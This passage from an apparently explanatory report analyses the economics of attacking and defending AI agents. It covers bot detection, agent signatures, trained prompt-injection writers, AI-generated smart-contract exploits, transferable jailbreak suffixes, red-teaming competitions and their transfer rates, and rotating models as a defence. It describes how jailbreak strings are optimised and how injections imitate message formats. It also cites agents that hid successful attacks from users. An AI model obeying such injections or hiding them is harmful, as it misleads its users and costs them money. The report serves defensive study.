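On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No later ruling seems to have been reported, so as of early December 2026 Perplexity faces no injunction, but the dispute is unresolved.

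Amazon also blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon that weekend began to see a notice that it was unauthorised. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to collect customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. The block shows that Amazon can recognise at least some agents that don't identify themselves, but not how well it would work if Meta tried to evade it.

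### When the bot is a customer

A detector that sorts visitors into people and bots has no good category for an AI agent shopping for a customer, because the visit is automated but blocking it turns away the customer.

Customers' agents also make the base-rate problem worse. Suppose that 100 of the site's 10,000 visits come from hostile bots, 300 from customers' agents and 9,600 from people. A detector that flags 95% of all automated visits and 1% of people would flag 95 hostile bots, 285 customers' agents and 96 people. Only 20% of the flagged visits would be hostile, even though the detector would recognise automation as well as before, because automation would no longer be a good sign of hostility.

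Some agents may be impossible to recognise this way. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that an agent working inside a customer's own browser or app can look exactly like the customer. The Ninth Circuit's ruling could encourage this design, because it protects an agent that works through the user's computer more clearly than one that contacts the website from its maker's servers.

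### Agents that sign their requests

Websites could stop guessing about some visitors if agents identified themselves. Programs have long been able to send a name with each request, but any other program can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, replaces this unsupported claim with a cryptographic signature.

The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed address on its website. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the shop uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor can copy the operator's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

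This solves a narrower problem than bot detection. A valid signature proves which service sent a request, but not what the agent intends to do. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) points out that a site therefore still has to decide whether to let the agent in. For example, a ticket seller could verify that a request came from a well-known company's agent without learning whether the user is a fan or a reseller.

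The signature doesn't prove what the user agreed to, either, and a hijacked agent's requests would still carry a valid one.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes a related problem. When an agent acts for someone, the website can observe the agent but not the person. If one company's agents serve a million people and all use the same signature, a site can't use it to block one abusive user without blocking everyone else. A separate identity for each user would solve that, but it could also let websites recognise a person wherever their agent goes. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agent identification came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the IETF, which develops internet standards, and asks why websites need to identify agents at all and what this means for the people behind them.

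Agents may also have a reason not to sign. Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves and to leave if it refuses them. Signing its requests makes an agent easy to block, so it may have a better chance of getting in if it looks like a customer. Agents will want to sign only if websites offer something in return, such as reliable access or fewer tests. Hostile bots won't sign anyway, so websites still need a way to handle unsigned visitors.

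Identification is therefore growing alongside detection, not replacing it. Image tests are the clearest evidence that evaders have a lasting advantage, because attacks have become cheaper while the tests can't be made much harder for people. Scoring systems such as reCAPTCHA's may still be in a cycle of attack and repair. They already rely partly on identity, since a visitor with an established Google account can often skip the image test.

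Loosemore recommends checking an agent's signature and its user's permission when the agent provides them, and limiting risky actions in every case. A shop could cap spending, ask the customer to confirm an unusual order and make purchases easy to reverse. These limits apply to a person, a customer's agent and a bot that has fooled the detector.

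## What attacks and defences cost

Bot makers mostly want money, so they will leave a weakness alone if exploiting it costs more than it brings in. In Go, training an exploiter took far less computing than training its target. In other settings, whether a specialised exploiter will usually beat a general agent that took far more computing to train depends on how often an attack works, what each success earns and how long the weakness lasts.

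### When an attack pays

Let F be the cost of finding an attack, and N the number of times the attacker can use it before someone repairs the target. Each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success earns g. The attack makes money if

N(pg − c) > F

Suppose an attack on a selling agent costs $500 to find and 10 cents to try, and each success earns $40. If it works 0.5% of the time, as the odd strategies did against GPT-5 in the coffee-bean market, the average profit per try is 10 cents and the attacker needs 5,000 tries to break even. If it works 30% of the time, the average profit is $11.90 and the attacker needs 43 tries.

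The table adds two more success rates and shows the effect of halving the gain or doubling the cost of a try:

| Success rate | Encounters to break even | With a gain of $20 | With a cost of 20 cents a try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | Never | Never |
| 11% | 117 | 239 | 120 |
| 30% | 43 | 85 | 43 |
| 81% | 16 | 32 | 16 |

An attacker raises p by searching for the attacks that work best. The table's 11% and 81% are the success rates in CAISI's hijacking tests before and after the testers developed attacks for one particular model. Searching adds to F, but the higher success rate can easily make up for that. If spending another $2,000 on searching raised the success rate from 0.5% to 30%, the attacker would break even after 211 encounters instead of 5,000.

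A defender lowers N by repairing the target quickly. If the attacker can meet the agent 100 times a day, the 0.5% attack takes 50 days to break even and the 30% attack takes less than half a day. If the defender repairs the target after one week, the first attacker loses $430 and the second makes a profit of $7,830.

A spending cap lowers what an attacker gains from each success, while a fee, a puzzle or a tarpit raises the cost of each try. Either can make an attack that rarely succeeds permanently unprofitable, but doubling the cost of a try makes almost no difference to an attack that works 30% of the time.

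In the model, every success earns the same amount and every attempt costs the same. This doesn't fit the XRP trade on Polymarket well, because a failed attempt there would have cost about seven times as much as a successful one. The model also leaves out the risk of arrest.

### A small model trained to bargain

The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest model it beat has about a trillion. The buyer practised by haggling over 802 real products with a seller that ran on the same base model. It trained for about 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each, roughly 30,000 in total. The paper gives no cost in dollars.

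The buyer's score was the share it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. It scored 1 if it paid only what the item had cost the seller, 0 if there was no deal, and −1 if it offered more than its budget. These are the average scores on products it had not seen in training:

| Seller | Trained buyer, 30 billion parameters | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2 Thinking, about 1 trillion parameters |
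|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

In one example, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that had cost the seller about $23. Before training, the buyer opened at $50 and soon offered its whole budget. After training, it opened at $10 and paid $30.

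The last row of the table may overstate the trained buyer's score. The paper gives 0.41 as both the buyer's average score and its average share of the gap in completed deals, but a quarter of its talks with GPT-5.4 failed and should have scored zero. If 0.41 is the figure for completed deals, the buyer's average score would be about 0.31. GPT-5.4's score would fall to about 0.17 on the same reading, so the trained buyer would still be well ahead.

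The larger models had only a prompt to work from, so the experiment shows that training can matter more than size. It doesn't show how a trained small model would do against a trained large one. The software stopped the seller from selling below cost, which ruled out the worst kind of loss. The buyer learned only to haggle over the price of one item at a time.

Unlike the Go exploiter, which lost to amateurs, this buyer improved at its task in general and did well against a seller it had not encountered before. The researchers did not train an exploiter against it, so it may have weaknesses they did not find.

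### Small models that write prompt injections

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained an even smaller attacker, with 1.5 billion parameters, to write prompt injections against agents doing tasks such as banking and booking travel. It had up to 260 tries for each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and these tries took about an hour and a half on one graphics card.

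The trained attacker succeeded on 58% of 949 combinations against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% against GPT-4.1 nano and 11% against GPT-5 nano. The best human-written attack succeeded on 24%, 20% and 2%. This comparison favours the trained attacker, which got 260 tries, while the human-written attacks were fixed texts. A fairer comparison is with a method that changed its text at random and had the same number of tries and the same scoring. It succeeded on 34% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

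Chen and colleagues also attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. On 32 of the hardest combinations, the best human-written attack succeeded once and the trained attacker succeeded seven times. The attacker had less than a fortieth as many parameters as the target.

These percentages give the share of combinations on which the search found a text that worked, so they describe what an attacker gets for spending F. They can't be used as p, which depends on how often a successful text works again. When Chen and colleagues tried texts developed against GPT-5 nano on four other models, for one fixed goal, the average success rates ranged from 2% to 45%.

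The targets were small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that earlier methods of training an attacking model fail completely against the most capable models available. The attacking model never succeeds, so it gets no reward to learn from. In the break-even model, F then has no clear upper limit, and the attacker may spend the money and find no working attack.

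Newer models may also be harder to hijack because they check with the user first. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification so consistently that the benchmark, which is designed for agents that act immediately, could not test it properly.

### Scanning smart contracts for profit

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain. The liquidity pools in which the sandwich bots traded are one example. Smart contracts are usually ordinary software rather than AI agents, so these studies measure what an AI attacker costs when its target is not an AI. They are useful because an attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the blockchain and see exactly how much the exploit would have earned.

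Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, gave six language models the tools to read a contract, write an attack and test it. At least one model found a working attack on 26 of 36 contracts that real attackers had already exploited. The 432 runs cost about $335 in total.

Gervais and Zhou then worked out when scanning new contracts would pay. Suppose one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, a scan costs $3, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find the flaw first. If the flaw is worth V dollars, the attacker's average return per scan is 0.001 × V/2, so the attacker breaks even when V is $6,000. The defender receives only a bounty, which Gervais and Zhou set at 10% of V, and so needs a flaw worth $60,000 to break even.

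The tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty, so it applies only to outsiders who search other people's contracts. A contract's owner stands to lose all of V and so also breaks even at $6,000. If the owner scans before launch and the scan finds the flaw, the break-even point falls to $3,000 because there is no race to find it first. Checking one contract costs its owner $3, while an attacker pays about $3,000 to find one flawed contract among 1,000. Attackers can still profit from owners who never check.

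Gervais and Zhou estimate that o3-pro, the best of the six models, had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real attack took place if it started as soon as the flaw appeared. The chance fell to 27% if it started a day later and 21% if it started a week later.

Their figures contradict their claim that scanning with o3-pro would remain profitable after a 30-day delay if one contract in 1,000 had a flaw. They cap an exploit's value at $20,000, so after a delay of only one week the average return would be at most $4.20 a contract, against a cost of about $6. One of their charts puts the threshold for profit at six flawed contracts in 1,000, which is more believable.

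Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic, tried the same thing on contracts with no known flaws. In October 2025 they had GPT-5 scan 2,849 of them in simulation, at an average of $1.22 each. It found two flaws, together worth $3,694, and the scans cost $3,476 in total. In the break-even model, p is 2/2,849, g is $1,847 and c is $1.22, which gives a profit of about 8 cents a contract.

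At 8 cents each, it would take about 6,500 contracts to recover even $500 of development costs. Only 2,849 of the more than 9 million contracts launched on one blockchain in six months passed the researchers' filters, so this attacker would probably have lost money after development costs. However, someone else used one of the two flaws four days later to take about $1,000.

According to Xiao and colleagues, the amount of text that Claude models needed to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations. If the cost of every scan fell by as much, the average profit would rise from 8 cents to about 93 cents a contract. That average can mislead, though, because a few contracts hold most of the money. In a separate test on contracts exploited in 2025, two accounted for 92% of what the models could have taken.

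Spending more on the model doesn't guarantee a better attack. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploiting contracts at $0.37 a case, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. All three are general-purpose models, so a cheap model can do well at this task without being specialised for it.

The same benchmark is less encouraging for defenders, who still have to fix a flaw correctly even if they find it first. The best model at identifying the type of flaw succeeded in 56.4% of cases, but the best at repairing flaws succeeded in only 23.4%.

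### What happens when both sides spend more

These studies mostly give each side a fixed budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) varied both budgets. It used models of up to 14 billion parameters, most of them set up to sort text, for example into spam and genuine email. The attacks added a short piece of text to make the model give the wrong answer. The defence was adversarial training, which means training the model on known attacks.

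A model's size alone was not a reliable defence. On the spam task, one model was more vulnerable than another that had about a fiftieth of its parameters. Giving the attack more computing power steadily raised its success rate, even against models with adversarial training. This matches the break-even model's assumption that an attacker can raise p by increasing F.

For every model size in the study, the attack succeeded more often if both sides doubled their computing. When the defender doubled its computing, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep its success rate at 2%.

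But the attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, a large enough model with adversarial training could eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. They didn't test models that large, and sorting email is much simpler than negotiating or using a bank account. One of their main attacks also needed access to the model's internals, which attackers usually don't have with a commercial model.

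### Costs across the cases

The table brings together the costs from this section and the earlier ones. The last column marks which of them fit the break-even model.

| Case | Attacker's cost | Attacker's result | Defender's cost | Fits the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 2,223 GPU-days | Won 97% of games | 5,396 GPU-days for nine rounds of attack and defence | No: computing time only |
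| Profit search against negotiators | Up to about 60 prompts, each tried in several games | Surplus of 39 to 65 in the ultimatum game, up from about 20 | A short list of rules | No: no prices |
| Small trained buyer | About 30,000 practice negotiations | 77% of the gap with a neutral seller | Not tested | No: no prices |
| Project Deal | None, since nobody attacked | About $2.50 an item for the side with the better model | A better model | No: no attack |
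| Ethereum sandwich bots | Months of planning and deposits of 512 ether | $20 million to $25 million | Several patches within days | No: one event |
| XRP contract on Polymarket | $6,200, with about $43,000 at risk | About $34,000 | Not reported | Partly: failure costs far more than success |
| Grok's wallet | A post on X | $150,000 to $200,000, mostly returned | Not reported | No: one event |
| Decoys for web applications | Not reported | Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 5 of 40 | $2.00 to $2.40 an application | No: defender's cost only |
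| Image tests on websites | 2.4 cents a challenge | Solved 61% | Visitors' time | Partly: no figure for the gain |
| Small injection writer | Up to 260 tries a task | Succeeded on 11% to 58% of tasks | Not measured | No: no prices |
| Smart-contract scan | $1.22 a contract | $1,847 a flaw, in simulation | About the same for an owner's scan | Yes, apart from F |

Only the smart-contract scan gives p, g and c in dollars, and it was barely profitable. We know about the three thefts and trades with the largest returns because they worked. Other attackers may have spent money on similar attempts and earned nothing, so these three cases can't show what an attacker should expect to make.

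### Which costs to compare

Some of the cheap attackers in these cases depended on expensive models. The profit search used GPT-5.2 as its attacker. In the coffee-bean market, the expensive model exploited the cheap one: GPT-5 did most damage to the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The 1.5-billion-parameter injection writer used GPT-4o-mini to judge which of its attempts were most promising. Without that help, its success rate against GPT-5 nano on banking tasks fell from 37% to 25%.

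An earlier automated attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its injections. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with their own small model and fewer tries, it succeeded on only 14% of the same banking tasks. They suggest that more capable models write better attacks.

But the attacker paid only a small fee for each use of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the owner of a negotiating agent does, and not the cost of training them. Each model's developer spreads that cost over all its customers, so comparing an exploiter's budget with the full cost of training its target makes the attack look more cost-effective than it is. The useful comparison is between marginal costs, meaning what an attacker must spend to find and use one more attack and what a defender must spend to find and repair one more weakness.

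Attackers and defenders can look much more alike on that measure, because a defender can run the same search before releasing the agent. OpenAI has an internal model for this, GPT-Red, which *Climbing the Hill* says has reportedly succeeded at finding prompt injections that work on frontier models. OpenAI has not released it, so outsiders can't use it for attacks or check how well it works.

Most of the money may go to searching for weaknesses. In the nine-round contest over KataGo, training the exploiters took about 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. A developer can spread the cost of searching over all its customers, while an attacker has to recover it from the targets it reaches before the developer fixes the weakness.

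Suppose an attacker uses the 30% attack from the first example on a target 100 times a day, and the target loses as much as the attacker gains. The attack then costs the target's owner $1,200 a day. A $500 search pays for itself if it brings the repair forward by about ten hours. But if the repair makes the agent turn down 30 honest deals a day, each worth $40 to the owner, it costs the owner as much as the attack did.

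A defender who searches for weaknesses before the attacker does is still at a disadvantage, because the attacker needs only one that the defender missed, as happened with the hardened KataGo. A spending cap avoids this problem because it lowers g even for attacks that nobody has found yet.

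## When competing agents run on the same model

An attacker can also recover the cost of a search by using the same attack on many targets. Two competing shops may build their selling agents on the same foundation model. If an attack exploits a weakness in the model itself, it may work on both. In the break-even model, this gives the attacker more uses (N) for the same search cost (F).

### What rivals share

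Agents built on the same model share what it learned in training about how to treat a stranger's text, when to believe a claim and when to give way in a negotiation. They can still differ, because each company writes its own instructions, chooses the agent's tools and decides how the agent may use them. Some companies also train the model further.

These differences can affect how much money an owner loses when an agent is deceived. Suppose the same lie about a rival supplier fools two purchasing agents. If one agent can spend up to $10,000 without approval and the other must ask a manager about every order, the lie may cost the first agent's owner thousands of dollars and the second's nothing.

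But a common model makes the attacker's preparation much easier. The attacker can rent the model, give it instructions like the target's and practise against it without alerting the target's owner, much as the Go researchers practised against a frozen KataGo. The attacker must know which model the target uses, but agents often reveal that, as *Say Shibboleth* showed using decoy servers.

### From open models to commercial ones

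An attacker can sometimes practise on a different model from the one they plan to attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, the user is the attacker.

The researchers used small open models, whose weights anyone can download. A program altered a short string of text piece by piece and kept the changes that made the models more likely to comply with a harmful request. The researchers then added the finished strings to 388 harmful requests and sent them to commercial models:

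| Commercial model | Complied with the request alone | Complied with at least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

A single string worked less often, with the best one succeeding about 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 24% on GPT-4. PaLM 2's figure also overstates how often a single response would comply, because the researchers checked eight responses to each input and counted a success if any of them complied.

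Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the strings worked so well on GPT-3.5. Extra training of this kind can therefore make models from different companies more alike. The strings transferred less well when the program ran for too long, probably because they had begun to fit the peculiarities of the open models.

### What the public competitions found

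Gray Swan, an AI security company, has since paid members of the public to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, success rates ranged from 1.5% to 6.7% depending on the model, and Anthropic's Claude models resisted attacks best.

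Each job had its own instructions and tools, so the competition gives some idea of whether one attack can work on different products that share a model. One template, with little changed except the harmful task, succeeded in 58% of the jobs on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On two models from other companies, it succeeded in 33%. But this template was unusually versatile, and most attacks were tailored to one model and one job.

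When the researchers tried attacks that had worked on one model against others, they found that models from the same company tended to have similar weaknesses. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were also more likely than the rest to work on other models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a later competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK institute, CAISI and several AI companies. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

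The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model:

| Model the attack had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44 to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1 to 5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25 to 64% on weaker models |

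An attack that had succeeded against a model once did not always succeed again, but on the Claude and GPT models it worked at least half the time. A rival running the same model with the same instructions would therefore be in serious danger from a copied attack, though the attack might still fail.

Switching from Opus to another company's model would have offered limited protection against the attacks that beat Opus, because at least 44% of them also worked on each of the other models. These rates come from only 44 attacks, so a measured rate of 44% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 30% to 60%. Participants could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model to another, which may have raised these rates.

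Attacks developed against Sonnet were the only ones from another model that worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. Sonnet and Opus are from the same family and may share a weakness, but Haiku is also in that family, and attacks developed against it did not pass 10% on Opus. Another possible explanation is that Sonnet was one of the hardest models to beat, and attacks on hard models generally transferred well.

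In the competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, one participant wrote an attack template that, with small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 jobs. The paper suggests that such attacks may exploit a shared weakness in how models follow instructions.

All these rates probably overstate the danger to commercial products. The attackers could see the whole conversation before they wrote the injection, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters. Most of the models also had to act without reasoning first.

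A company can stop many copied attacks with instructions in its agent's prompt. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed attacks developed against other models, and 25% worked when the prompt contained neither of two warnings against following injected instructions. About 7% worked when it contained one or both.

The attacks that did succeed tended to work on both gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B, two unrelated models. If success on one model had been independent of success on the other, about eight attacks would have worked on both, but 62 did. Nearly all the successful attacks imitated the format in which a model receives messages from its user or its tools, exploiting the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data.

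Gray Swan held more rounds in 2026, at least until August (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In October it began its largest competition yet, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). There seem to be no published transfer figures from these later rounds, so it is unclear how well attacks transfer between the leading models of late 2026.

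### Mistakes that models have in common

Language models also make many of the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models tested on questions with more answer choices, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

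Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, chose the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A company that picks a different brand from its rivals may therefore still get a similar model.

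Random guessing is a weak baseline because exam writers choose wrong answers that look plausible. Two models with nothing else in common could pick the same one.

Still, models that fail on the same questions may also fail on the same attacks, because an exploit is an input that causes a mistake from which the attacker profits. But attackers search for unusual inputs, and models that make the same mistakes on ordinary exam questions may behave quite differently from one another on those. The trained Go exploiter, for example, rarely beat programs other than KataGo.

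Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more errors, but in the competition results, Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a model's score on a hard science exam and its resistance to injection. A developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Shared errors can do harm even without an attacker. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that each of two firms can gain by switching to a more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both can end up worse off because they share it.

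Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is any good. A firm's own judgement ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. A shared algorithm does better, ranking the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. These are one firm's chances of hiring the good applicant:

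| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

The algorithm improves a firm's chances whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance, slightly less than the 40.6% it had when both relied on their own judgement.

The loss comes from the firm that chooses second. When the first firm misses the good applicant, the second still finds that person 62.5% of the time if the firms judge independently, but only 50% of the time if they share the algorithm. In the shared case, the second firm uses the same list that led the first firm to the wrong choice.

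The effect may be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, sharing the algorithm lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, by about 0.2%. They can construct much worse cases, but under some standard assumptions about ranking errors there is no loss. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

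Applicants can lose out even if firms don't. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have had none. Every firm was filling the same job, so some of the 20% may have been unsuited to it.

Shopping agents on one model could cause a similar loss if they all overlooked the same good seller, but neither study tested that.

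### Many small losses or one large one

A shared weakness also changes when losses arrive. Suppose 1,000 shops use AI agents to sell goods, and each shop has a 1% chance each year of losing $10,000 to an attack. In one case, every shop has a different model and the losses are independent. In the other, all the shops use one model, and a successful attack hits them all.

| | 1,000 independent models | One shared model |
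|---|---|---|
| A shop's chance of losing $10,000 in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Average total loss in a year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of a year without any loss | 0.004% | 99% |
| Total loss in a very bad year | About $200,000 | $10 million |

If the shops used independent models, their total losses would exceed $200,000 less than once in 500 years, so an insurer with that much could pay almost every claim. The insurer would need $10 million to cover a single bad year if they all used the same model. But each shop's own risk is the same either way, so no shop has much reason to pay extra for an unusual model.

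The shared risk is also harder to notice. About ten shops lose money every year when their models are independent, and the others can learn from them. With a shared model, there is a 90% chance that no shop will lose money for ten years, which could easily persuade everyone that the model is safe.

Real products fall between these two cases. Different models share some weaknesses, as the competitions showed, and products built on the same model differ in their instructions and permissions. Lending offers a precedent for the risk of sharing a model. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who compared lenders' methods of judging credit to a single crop exposed to one unexpected threat. The methods had become alike, and they failed together when economic conditions changed.

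### The case for sharing a model

The example assumes that the attack reaches every shop before anyone can stop it. If the attacker reaches only 100 shops a day and the model's developer repairs the weakness after two days, the attack costs $2 million instead of $10 million. The average loss falls to $20,000 a year, a fifth of the loss with independent models. One repair protects every shop, whether the developer makes it during an attack or before the model's wider release. The automated attacker in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) is meant to help fix weaknesses before that release.

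A developer can repair a weakness quickly only if somebody notices the attack. In most of the jobs in the 2026 study, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message hid it from the user, so real victims might not know there is anything to report. Companies that run their own copies of an open model also have to install the repair themselves. An update can also introduce a new weakness into every product at once.

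A leading model may also be much safer than the alternatives. Kahn reports that in Gray Swan's first competition, in 2024, some open models from Chinese companies failed within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic held out for many hours. The gap was still wide in November 2026. In a contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

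*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports similar results from jailbreak tests. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

A strong model with good instructions can resist many attacks. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to steal secrets by email from an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had added rules against obeying emails. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts. The challenge tested only one assistant, and many of the attempts may have been casual.

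If all 1,000 shops moved to a model with a 0.1% chance of failure instead of 1%, their average combined loss would fall from $100,000 a year to $10,000, even without a quick repair. A bad year would still cost them $10 million. They could reduce that to $500,000 without changing models by capping the losses of each shop's agent at $500.

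## Randomising and rotating models as a defence

A company could keep two models and choose one at random for each session, so that an attacker can't know in advance which weaknesses the model will have. Game theory gives an upper limit on how much this can help. In experiments with image classifiers and language models, it has often helped less than that.

### Choosing the odds

Suppose an attacker knows two exploits and has one try. The operator loses 10 if the attacker uses exploit A while model 1 is running, and 6 if the attacker uses exploit B while model 2 is running. Each exploit fails on the other model.

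If the operator always runs model 1, the attacker uses A and the operator loses 10. If it always runs model 2, the attacker uses B and the operator loses 6. Now let p be the probability of running model 1. Exploit A costs 10p on average and exploit B costs 6(1 − p). A higher p makes A worse and B milder, so the operator does best where the two are equal:

10p = 6(1 − p), which gives p = 0.375

Either exploit then causes an average loss of 3.75. Even an attacker who knows the exact odds can't do better, as long as the result of the draw stays hidden.

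The attacker can also guarantee that amount by using A 37.5% of the time and B the rest, which yields 3.75 on average whichever model the operator runs. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that the two sides' guarantees are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. This is the minimax theorem, and the shared amount is the value of the game, which the first section uses as the baseline for exploitability.

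The draw should come from a random-number generator, because language models are predictable when they choose for themselves, as the matching-pennies experiments showed.

### A weakness that both models share

Now add exploit C, which costs 5 on either model. No choice of odds can bring the average loss below 5, because the attacker can always use C. These are the operator's average losses against an attacker who picks the best exploit available:

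| Operator's choice | Exploits A and B | Exploits A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Always model 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Always model 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Model 1 with probability 0.375, draw hidden | 3.75 | 5 |
| Model 1 with probability 0.375, draw visible | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Rotation reduces the loss by 2.25 without C, but by only 1 with it. If C caused a loss of 6 or more, rotation would save nothing. The public competitions showed that real language models share weaknesses.

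### Attackers who see the draw or try again

In the table's last row, the attacker can find out which model is running before choosing an exploit. The operator then loses 10 in 37.5% of cases and 6 in the rest, which is worse than always running model 2. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) defines the attacker as someone who knows how the system works but not how the random draw will turn out. Keeping the draw secret is hard with language models, because a decoy server can often get an agent to name its model.

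Repeated attempts are just as damaging. If the operator redraws the model each time and failed attempts carry no penalty, the attacker can keep using A. The chance that A succeeds at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.625⁵, or about 90%. Even with two tries, the average loss is about 6.1 if the attack ends at the first success, so the operator would do slightly better by always running model 2. With unlimited tries, any chance of running model 1 eventually leads to a loss of 10.

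Picking a model at random once for each customer and keeping it doesn't solve this. If A fails, the attacker knows that model 2 is running and switches to B, so the average loss is 7.5 again.

The operator therefore needs to detect failed attempts or penalise them. If it notices a failed attempt and blocks the attacker before the next one, the loss stays at 3.75, though an attacker with many accounts can get around a block. If the attacker gains whatever the operator loses, a penalty of more than 10 for each failure makes both exploits unprofitable at these odds.

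### Image classifiers that choose at random

Most research on random defences concerns programs that sort images into categories. An attacker tries to make such a program choose the wrong category by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice.

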